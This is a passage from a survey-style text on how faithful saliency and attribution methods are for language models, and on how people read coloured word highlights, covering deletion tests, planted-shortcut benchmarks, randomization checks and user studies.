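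Deletion is harder to interpret when a model writes text, because the model may fill the gap from memory. Rezaee and colleagues found that this limited comprehensiveness for all the methods they tested on biographies. If someone deletes the sentence that gives a famous singer's birthplace, the model may still name the right city, so the unchanged answer does not show whether the model used the sentence when it was there. The results also depend on how change is measured. When Rezaee and colleagues compared answers by embedding similarity, methods that looked for matching words did better, because the sentences they picked shared words with the answer.

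### Inputs unlike the training data

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give a definition of faithfulness that exposes a weakness in all these tests. They call a set of scores faithful for a particular model, a particular kind of change and a particular tolerance if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the observed effect of the change to within the tolerance.
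- **Validity:** the model's training included that kind of change, or explicitly prepared the model for it.

Suppose the scores predict that removing a word will lower a logit by 2.0, and the logit falls by 1.7. With a tolerance of 0.5, the scores meet the agreement condition. But if the model wasn't trained on texts with missing words, part of that drop may come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of the word. Deleting "not" from "The service was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence, but keeping only "not good" leaves a fragment, and replacing words with zero vectors creates an input that no real text could produce.

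Madsen and colleagues deal with this by changing how they train the model. Their Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, learns by restoring text with a random share of the tokens replaced by a mask token. Because the model is trained on masked text, a tester can use the mask as the baseline. This does not help anyone explaining a model that somebody else trained in the ordinary way.

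Another option is to replace a word with words that plausibly fit. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, calculate

score = log [P(answer | prompt) / average of P(answer | prompt with another token in that place)]

where the average covers the whole vocabulary and weights each token by how probable the model finds it in that place. Suppose the answer "negative" has a probability of 0.90 when the word is "not" and 0.10 when it is "very" or "really". If the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 in that position, the average is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.34. The score for "not" is log(0.90/0.34), or about 0.97.

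In one of their examples, a small model from Meta's open Llama family read a passage about the Cassini space probe and gave a muddled answer about the probe's launch date. The second half of the word "Passage", which introduced the text, had a negative score, which means that other tokens in its place made that answer more likely. When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model wrote a coherent answer. They tried the method on only seven prompts and only on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The method also takes a lot of computation because it averages over a whole vocabulary for every token.

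### Scores that leave more text in place

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed softer versions of the deletion tests to reduce the problem of strange inputs. For sufficiency, a program keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces the token's embedding with zeros. A token with a score of 0.8 therefore stays in about eight runs out of ten. For comprehensiveness, the program does the opposite, so the token stays in about two. The program then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original ones. Soft sufficiency is

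(D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is this distance and D₀ is the distance when the whole input is zeros. If D₀ is 0.8 and D is 0.6, the result is 0.25. Negative results count as 0.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these tests favor methods that leave more text in place. Suppose two methods rank the words of a 200-word review identically, but one gives them an average score of 0.4 and the other 0.2. The test keeps about 80 words for the first method and 40 for the second. The model's output will usually stay closer to the original when more of the review is left, so the first method looks better despite the identical ranking.

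Huang and Chan measured the effect on IMDb film reviews using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Random scores kept an average of 80 words per review, while five attention and gradient methods kept 17 to 21. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, kept 62 words and had the highest soft sufficiency, at 0.138. Random scores came second with 0.132, and the best of the other methods reached 0.089.

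Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text. It raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the new scores have a given average:

(1/m) × sum over all m tokens of sᵢ^α = π

For example, the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 average 0.29. To keep 45% of the text, the program sets α to 0.5, which takes the square root of each score and gives 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These scores average 0.45 and stay in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the resulting curve.

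With this correction, random scores came last on average sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral 7B, another open model. No method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. On SST2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, random scores had higher comprehensiveness than every method on one model and every method except Grad-ELLM on the other.

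Either many saliency scores contain little information about these models, or the corrected test is still poor at detecting that information. Huang and Chan found that the methods did better than random only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. They could not tell whether the models need a lot of context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The corrected test also still replaces embeddings with zeros, so its inputs remain unlike natural text.

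### Planting the right answer

Deletion tests are run without an independent record of which words mattered. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created one in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by teaching models a rule that the researchers had chosen.

Models often learn such shortcuts by accident. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which film-review classifiers largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". For their own experiment, they invented two tokens and added them to copies of ordinary examples. There were three kinds of shortcut:

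- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- The order of two tokens determines the label.

The extra examples made each training set 20% larger. For shortcuts with two tokens, the researchers also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model had to learn the whole rule.

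They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test examples where only the shortcut predicted the label, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models of the same design trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the answers, so a good highlighting method should give them the highest scores.

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the top-scoring tokens that were planted. They checked the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. They tested each method on each combination of three datasets and three shortcuts, giving nine tests on BERT, a transformer from 2018, and nine on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

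| Method | Precision on BERT | Precision on LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

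The gradient norm, one of the simplest methods, did best on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the planted tokens in most of the tests. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT, but for film reviews its precision fell from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token that had to be paired with another.

Small choices in the calculation had large effects. The norm of the gradients and their mean use the same list of numbers, but positive and negative entries cancel out in the mean, so entries of 0.5 and −0.5 have a norm of about 0.71 and a mean of 0. For single tokens in short film-review sentences, changing the baseline of integrated gradients from zeros to BERT's mask token raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

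LIME generally did better when it replaced words with the token for unknown words than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that this is partly because BERT's general training includes mask tokens but its training on the specific task does not. If so, this is another example of the validity problem, because even a token from the model's own vocabulary can be unfamiliar in the specific task.

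Precision also does not measure how far down the list a missed token is. In one test on the LSTM, the gradient norm and the mean had similar precision, 0.56 and 0.60. But to find both planted tokens, a person would have had to read an average of 13 words down the list ranked by the norm and 21 down the list ranked by the mean.

This is better evidence than a deletion score because the researchers knew the right answer. However, it covers only English texts with two possible labels and rules that depend on one or two tokens, and Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once. Their results support using the gradient norm to look for simple shortcuts in BERT, but don't show that it would find the reasons for a long answer from a modern chatbot.

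### Randomizing the network

Another check is to replace the model's learned numbers with random ones and compare the highlighting before and after. The randomized network has learned nothing about sentiment, so highlighting that stays much the same cannot show what the original model learned. For instance, a method that always darkens rare words might mark "superb" in both networks.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image models in 2018. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) summarizes their finding that saliency maps can still look plausible after randomization. The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, found apparent responses to the emotions in the pictures.

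To reproduce the problem in a language model, the 2025 paper used a version of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each sentence and searched the layers for patterns that correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Some correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, and a simple classifier trained on the hidden states predicted the sentiment better than expected. The hidden states carried some information about the words in each sentence, even though the network had not learned to recognize sentiment. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but a classifier's success is harder to dismiss, so it has to be compared with the result of training the same classifier on a random network, as well as with chance.

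The paper recommends turning this comparison into a statistical test. A researcher could calculate the comprehensiveness of a method's highlights on the trained model and on 20 randomized copies. If the trained model's value is the highest of the 21, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. It is also useful to compare the trained model with copies in which only part of the network is randomized, or with a model trained on shuffled labels.

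A method that fails this check is not showing what the model learned. Passing is weaker evidence, because highlights that change after randomization may still have been wrong before it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that people can deliberately make highlights misleading without changing the model's predictions.

### A mathematical limit

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular scores cannot reliably answer a question that people often use them for. The question is how the output would change if one input changed somewhat. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

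- The scores add up to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline.
- If every input contributes separately, each one gets the score it would get on its own.
- The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including those made of straight-line pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent.
- The input can vary continuously, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the question is about.

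Integrated gradients and SHAP meet the conditions on scores. Under these assumptions, for any two ways the output could respond near the real input, some pair of models responds in those two ways but has the same score.

When a method's scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, an input's score alone doesn't show whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. For example, suppose two models each have one input, x, with a baseline of 0 and a real value of 1. Model A's output is x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls in a straight line, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, so any such method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

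Bilodeau and colleagues state the limit in terms of two rates, the share of rises in the output that a person correctly identifies and the share of falls that the person correctly identifies. Across all the models the theorem allows, no rule based on the score can guarantee that the two rates add up to more than 1, which is the total that tossing a coin gives.

This is a worst-case result, so it may not hold for trained models. The researchers therefore tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

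None of these experiments used text, and deleting a word changes the input abruptly rather than gradually. However, the toy models in the previous section have a similar problem, because their Shapley values are identical but deleting a word affects each model differently.

The theorem doesn't rule out answering narrower questions. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all the usual methods work for a model that is a simple weighted sum. People can also test a question directly, without the scores. For example, one more run of the model shows whether a label would change without the word "not". Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. That estimate assumes a known limit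 on how steeply the output can change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit on ranking inputs by importance. When two inputs carry much the same information, equally good models can rely on different ones. For example, if "superb" and "excellent" nearly always appear together in the training reviews, one training run might produce a model that relies on "superb" and another a model that relies on "excellent". A method that ranks the two words must either change their order between the models or be wrong about one of them. It can avoid both problems only by leaving the words unranked. Highlights from one version of a model may therefore not apply after the developer retrains it, even if its accuracy is the same.

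### Attention weights as highlights

Attention weights are convenient to use as highlights because a transformer already calculates them. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether these weights explain a model's output. According to Shilpika and colleagues, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could lead to similar predictions.

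An attention block can produce the same output from different attention weights. If two tokens have the same transformed vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same weighted sum as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The highlighting would be darker on the first word in one case and on the second word in the other.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the value of attention as an explanation depends on what counts as an explanation and how researchers test it. Attention weights accurately describe one step of the calculation, how a particular block mixed its inputs, but they don't show what would happen to the output if a word were missing.

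In a 2020 paper, Bastings and Filippova asked why people use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist. Saliency methods are designed to relate the input to the output, while attention weights describe only part of the path between them. Bastings and colleagues later cited the paper to support the claim that attention has weak predictive power.

Newer tests don't settle the matter. In Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test, attention from the last layer did about as well as the gradient methods. Attention's average comprehensiveness was slightly below that of random scores on one model (0.768 against 0.779) and slightly above it on the other (0.507 against 0.499). Attention weights seem to give some information about which words matter, but so do methods with a clearer connection to the output.

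### Disagreement between methods

Different highlighting methods often give different results for the same sentence. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, BERT classified a film-review sentence containing the name "Eastwood". The gradient norm gave the name the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer checking whether the model had linked certain names to certain labels could have found support for either answer, depending on the method.

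*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four benchmarks. The median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But the 2026 paper argues that most such comparisons show little about which method is right, because the methods calculate different things, as occlusion and Shapley values do for the "not good" model.

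Disagreement between methods is informative when they explain the same output, use the same units of text and baseline, and alter the text in the same way. The paper recommends checking these settings before drawing conclusions. Agreement also calls for caution, because two methods that share an unsuitable baseline may make the same mistake.

### Newer models and long prompts

Comparisons on newer models have not produced a clear winner. Jantsch and colleagues tested their method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, against gradient, attention and other methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their method did best on every dataset when they masked the top-scoring tokens. On film reviews, where many words contribute to the sentiment, all the other methods did much worse than on the other tasks. *DMDIntel* also reports that its method came first or second in every masking comparison. In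 Huang and Chan's tests, their own method led on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency. Each group chose the tests for the method it was introducing, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

Long prompts cause more problems for saliency methods. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid an invented password in a long, irrelevant text and asked models to repeat it. After checking that the model had answered correctly, they calculated what share of the total saliency score fell on the password sentence, the general instructions and the question. The rest of the text was irrelevant to the answer, so its scores should have been near zero.

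The table shows this share for Mistral 7B. The first row is what a method would achieve by giving every token the same score.

| Method | Prompt of 1,000 tokens | Prompt of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP, based on Shapley values | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2, which learns from attention weights | 20.4% | 5.6% |
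| Attention Bias Optimization, the researchers' own method | 45.3% | 15.4% |

On 10,000-token inputs, none of the six existing methods put more than 6% of its score on relevant text, and results on a 14-billion-parameter model were similar. Much of the rest fell on punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Highlighting based on these scores would spread colour over thousands of words unrelated to the answer.

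The percentages are low partly because the text is long. At 10,000 tokens, only about 72 were relevant. On average, AT2 scored a relevant token about eight times as high as an irrelevant one, but there were so many irrelevant tokens that their scores added up to 94% of the total. Highlighting only the highest-scoring passages might therefore work better than colouring the whole prompt, although the averages do not show whether the password sentence was among those passages.

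Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the rankings are still useful. They deleted the 90% of tokens with the lowest scores from long question-answering prompts and gave the rest to Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The model answered 65% of the questions correctly with Attention Bias Optimization, 56% with AT2, 41% with the gradient norm and less than 4% with the random-guess baseline.

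## How people read coloured text and what they learn from it

Readers see saliency scores as colours, and whoever makes the picture has to choose which colour represents each score. Even when the scores describe the model correctly, readers may misjudge which words mattered.

### From scores to colours

Models split many words into pieces, so a program that colours whole words has to merge the pieces' scores first. As with whole sentences, the way it does this can change which one looks darker. If "taste" and "less" score 0.1 and 0.5, "tasteless" looks darker than a word that scores 0.4 if the program adds the scores or takes the larger one, but lighter if it averages them. (The numbers in the examples here are invented unless they come from a named study.)

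The program then scales the scores to between 0 and 1, for example by dividing them all by the largest one. The result depends on whether this is the largest score in the same text or in a whole collection. The table shows four words from two restaurant reviews. Deleting "awful" lowers the probability of "negative" by 80 percentage points, and deleting "dated" lowers it by 4.

| Word | Score | Scaled within its own review | Scaled across both reviews |
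|---|---|---|---|
| "awful" (review A) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "slow" (review A) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "dated" (review B) | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "quiet" (review B) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Scaling within each review makes the two pictures identical, and "dated" gets the darkest colour although it hardly affected the label. Scaling across reviews keeps the difference. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) scaled across texts by dividing every SHAP score by 0.405, the largest in its data, so a score of 0.10 had about a quarter of the full colour in every sentence. But with this method, one extreme score makes all the other texts look pale.

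Next, the program needs a colour scale. The one in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) runs from white to red. A screen mixes red, green and blue light, each with a strength from 0 to 255. For a scaled score s, this scale keeps red at 255 and sets green and blue to 255 × (1 − s). A score of 0.25 gives a pale pink (255, 191, 191), and 0.05 gives (255, 242, 242), which is hard to tell from white.

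A colour scale that runs in one direction, such as white to red, cannot show whether a word counted for or against the label. Hase and Bansal give the example of a film review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which a model labelled positive. LIME gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23, meaning that it counted against the positive label. On a white-to-red scale, the word would stay white if the program set negative scores to zero, or turn red, as if it had supported the label, if the program dropped the minus sign. A scale with two directions, such as blue for negative and red for positive, avoids this as long as white stands for zero. If the program instead assigns blue to the lowest score and red to the highest, and the scores run from −0.1 to 0.9, white falls at 0.4 and a word with a positive score of 0.1 looks blue.

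Some tools also use a cut-off, so that only the top words are coloured. Hase and Bansal showed five words for each LIME explanation. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, kept the top 10% of tokens, which is 20 tokens in a text of 200. A cut-off reduces clutter, but the 21st token stays white even if its score is almost the same as the 20th, and 20 tokens are coloured even if none of them mattered much. A cut-off can also make methods look very different. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven methods on film reviews, and in 20 of the 21 pairs, the two methods shared at most 30% of their highlighted tokens, while two random selections would share 10% on average.

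### What readers see in the colours

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people judge a word's importance by its colour alone. They showed 150 short sentences from online reviews to each of 50 crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. The participants believed that a model had classified the sentiment of each sentence. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which gave 7,500 ratings.

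The researchers coloured the words using a new set of random numbers for each participant, so a word's colour had no systematic connection with its length or meaning. They then fitted a statistical model that estimated each factor's effect separately and allowed for participants who generally gave high or low ratings.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so participants had broadly understood the scale. But several irrelevant factors also changed the ratings:

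- Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they rose because a longer word has a larger coloured box.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings drifted upwards as participants worked through the 150 sentences.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than fairly neutral words of the same colour.
- A word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence were darker.

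The last of these effects limits how much careful scaling can help. One participant gave a light pink "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. If readers compare each word with the darkest one nearby, they may overestimate a weak word in a pale sentence even when the program has scaled the colours across all texts.

Participants' comments also showed that they mixed the model's judgement with their own. One rated a red full stop 3 because they could not see why it would be important. Others treated a very light colour as no colour at all, and one wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a faintly tinted surname.

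The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who saw random colours on German sentences and believed that the model was checking facts. In a third study, 60 people saw English reviews with real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
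|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Place in the series of sentences | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

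Only word length mattered in all three studies. With so many tests, some of the effects that appeared once may be due to chance. A missing effect in the last column is also weak evidence that there is no effect, because only about 3,000 of that study's 9,000 ratings were for ordinary coloured text.

Some participants whose answers departed from the colours may have read them correctly but not believed them. The question was about the model, so someone who saw a full stop highlighted in red might still have doubted that it could decide the sentiment. Such doubt would still matter to someone using highlights to find a model's mistakes, because reliance on full stops is the kind of fault they would be looking for. Scepticism is a less likely explanation for the effect of word length.

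### Bar charts and corrected colours

The other ratings in the third study were for two alternatives to ordinary highlighting. One was a bar chart with a bar of the same width for every word and a fixed top and bottom. The other kept the colours but corrected them in advance. A program used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words readers would overrate or underrate. It then made the overrated words lighter and the underrated ones darker, and repeated the process in small steps.

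Bars removed the effect of word length. The corrected colours removed most of the upward drift over time but introduced a new distortion related to word length, which Schuff and colleagues considered just as bad. Neither alternative helped with most of the other factors. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to stop people from comparing words within a sentence, because a bar has a fixed maximum, but they did not. Bars also take up more space than coloured text, which would be a problem for a long prompt.

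### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi and colleagues suspected that the colour of "New" might affect how important "York" looks, because people do not read text one word at a time. They asked 100 people to rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Of these participants, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw colours based on SHAP scores.

With random colours, Jacovi and colleagues found that a word's rating shifted towards the colour of the word on its left if both belonged to the same phrase, so a dark "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. A neighbour outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word next to an unrelated dark word seemed less important than its colour implied. With SHAP scores, neighbours again affected the ratings, but within a phrase the rating shifted towards the colour of the word on the right, and only when the rated word had a low score.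 They think this may be because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other.

The study also reproduced the effects of word length and of drift over time. It describes the results as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting, and questions whether tools should keep showing importance word by word.

### Predicting what the model will do

Readers might misjudge individual words and still learn something useful about the model. Hase and Bansal tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. Any improvement should come from the explanations. The researchers used equal numbers of correct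 and incorrect model answers so that students could not succeed just by working out the right answers themselves.

The study compared five kinds of explanation and collected 2,166 predictions. For film reviews, students began with about 63% accuracy across the forward and counterfactual tests, and this rose by 1.0 percentage point with LIME's word weights. The 95% confidence interval was −8.6 to +10.6 points, so the true effect could be a useful gain or a harmful loss. None of the other four methods had a clear effect on text either. LIME did help when the task was predicting income from a table of personal data, where students' accuracy rose by 11 points.

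One of their examples shows how little people can learn from a list of weights. A model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The students had to predict its label for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which was negative. LIME had listed all three changed words, but with weights below 0.04, so nothing suggested that changing them would flip the label. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after the students had seen one of the explanations. The students saw the weights as numbers, but colours scaled within the sentence would have made these small weights look important.

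Pruthi and colleagues gave people more examples to learn from. They showed 30 crowdworkers 40 film reviews with highlights, then asked them to predict the model's label for 20 reviews without highlights. Ten people saw highlights from LIME, ten saw attention weights and ten saw random highlights.

| Highlights during learning | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| LIME | 68% |
| Attention weights | 69% |
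| Random | 75% |

The differences are not statistically significant, so they are not evidence that random highlights are better. With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large benefit, and it found no sign of one.

Some of the same highlights did help machines. Pruthi and colleagues trained a second BERT model to imitate the first on 1,000 reviews. The second model gave the same label as the first 91.5% of the time without highlights and 93.9% with highlights from attention weights. LIME highlights made no difference (91.3%). Attention highlights therefore contain some information about the model, but people may need far more than 40 examples to learn it.

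Studies should compare real explanations with random ones because people can do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted rental prices from tables of data. On one version of the data, people who saw SHAP scores as bar charts chose correctly 69.5% of the time. People who saw random bars chose correctly 60.2% of the time, also above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that some participants just picked the model with the smaller error on the example shown. On the same data, people who saw the weights of a simple linear model chose correctly only 46.7% of the time.

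### Changing the model's output

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue that predicting a model's output after seeing a few examples is too hard a test. A person might notice that a model associates "family" with fake reviews without knowing how much weight it gives that word relative to the others. The researchers therefore also asked people to change the model's output.

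The study's 173 crowdworkers worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, while the study's BERT model reached 90%, so participants had few useful ideas of their own about what the model might be using. Each person saw 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two practice reviews so that they would not forget what they had learned.

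For each review, participants first guessed the model's label. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence or change its label, without altering the experience the review described. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not invent rude staff. The model's label and confidence updated as they typed. During practice, most groups also saw highlights, which updated too, but nobody saw highlights in the test.

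Two groups saw explanations from a simpler, linear model, which gives every word one fixed weight. The researchers collected 13,700 more hotel reviews, labelled them with BERT and trained the linear model to imitate those labels. It agreed with BERT on 88% of these reviews. One group saw highlights based on the word weights, and the other saw the same highlights plus a list of the 20 strongest words for each label.

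| Shown during practice with BERT | Correct guesses | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in the test | Average fall in confidence in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the imitation model | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
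| The same highlights plus the word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. Integrated gradients helped people change labels while the highlights were on the screen, but not in the test. People with the word list changed about two and a half times as many labels in the test as people without explanations. The imitation model's highlights on their own may also have helped, but their advantage in the test was not significant at the 5% level.

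A likely reason is that the imitation model's weights are the same in every review. Someone who learns that "family" points to a fake review can use this again, whereas a word's score from LIME or integrated gradients applies to one review and may be different in the next. The word list also saves people from working out the pattern themselves. It is a global explanation, unlike the ordinary highlights, which are local.

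People paid attention to the highlights. The most strongly highlighted fifth of the words received between 32% and 49% of all deletions and substitutions, depending on the group. People who saw LIME explanations followed the highlights most closely, and two thirds of the first words they replaced came from that top fifth. Yet they changed no more labels than people who saw no explanations, and editing the words LIME highlighted lowered the model's confidence less than editing the words integrated gradients highlighted.

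### Whether the test or the unit is to blame

These results do not necessarily mean that highlights are useless. The best evidence that the test itself is part of the problem comes from Arora and colleagues, who ran a smaller version of the study on a linear classifier and used its own weights as highlights. The classifier calculates with those weights, so the highlights could hardly have been more faithful. People still guessed its label correctly only 54.5% of the time, against 53.1% without highlights. Failing to predict a model therefore does not prove that the highlights were wrong. Arora and colleagues also cite a study in which people could predict a linear model with two inputs but not one with eight, and a review has many more than eight words.

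But ordinary highlights did not help people learn, even when the task was easier. Highlights based on the linear classifier's own weights raised the share of labels people changed during practice from 8% to 37%, but in the test the figures were 15% and 16%. The highlights showed people how to edit the text on the screen, but people remembered little of use afterwards.

Another possibility is that single words are too small a unit. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, in place of a human reader. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions about short Wikipedia passages. The judge received a passage, the first question and another model's answer to it, and then predicted that model's answer to the second question. It did this once without an explanation and once with one.

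The explanations used scores from MExGen, which deletes parts of a text and compares the answers. They gave the top-scoring sentence or token in words instead of colouring it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| What the judge read | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
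| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Top sentence and top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top-scoring text rewritten more fluently by an AI | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Explanations that named a sentence helped considerably, but naming only a token had no effect. Naming both was less useful than naming the sentence alone. A token such as "1890" may mean little without the sentence that shows what the date refers to.

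It is less clear whether the judge had learned about the model or about the passage. Hong and Roth gave it one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning still added an average of 18 points, compared with 24 when the judge was predicting Llama itself, so most of the benefit came from information that would help with any model. The same could be true of the highlighted sentences. Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate the larger ones, with and without explanations, and the gains from highlighted sentences and tokens followed a different pattern from those with the judge.

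An AI judge may also differ from a person. It does not get tired, and it does not see colours, so long words and dark neighbours cannot distort its reading. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Stand-ins for human readers may be better at ranking explanations than at matching individual answers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reports that trained algorithms did better with explanations that helped people than with those that did not. Until someone repeats the sentence experiment with human readers, its result is a good reason to try larger units but not proof that people would benefit.

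Sun's 2026 thesis, which includes the earlier comparison of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases, also supports using larger units. In one fact-checking example, a useful pair links "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Colouring words separately cannot show this connection. Pairs of phrases did best on most of the properties Sun tested, including agreement with what people had marked as important. But single words did better on comprehensiveness, so the highlighting that best matched people's markings was not the most faithful by that measure.

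Larger units do not correct scores that point to the wrong place. Sun also tested whether highlights can show that a model took its answer from a supplied document and not from memory. If the document gives a false capital for a country and the model repeats it, for example, the highlight should fall on that name. Sun compared four methods on five models. MechLight, a new method based on the attention heads that carry information from the document, usually did best. Gradient-based methods, which are among the most widely used, did poorly. The results of all four methods depended on the position of the relevant text and the length of the document. A reader could therefore understand such a highlight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about where the answer came from.

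Readers can also choose the units of text themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people group words before the tool calculates Shapley values. In the paper's example, a model does not recommend a steak tartare restaurant to a customer who dislikes raw meat. Colouring whole sentences shows roughly where the reasons are. After the user separates "specialize in steak tartare" from "signature and only dish", the colours show that both facts affected the model's output.

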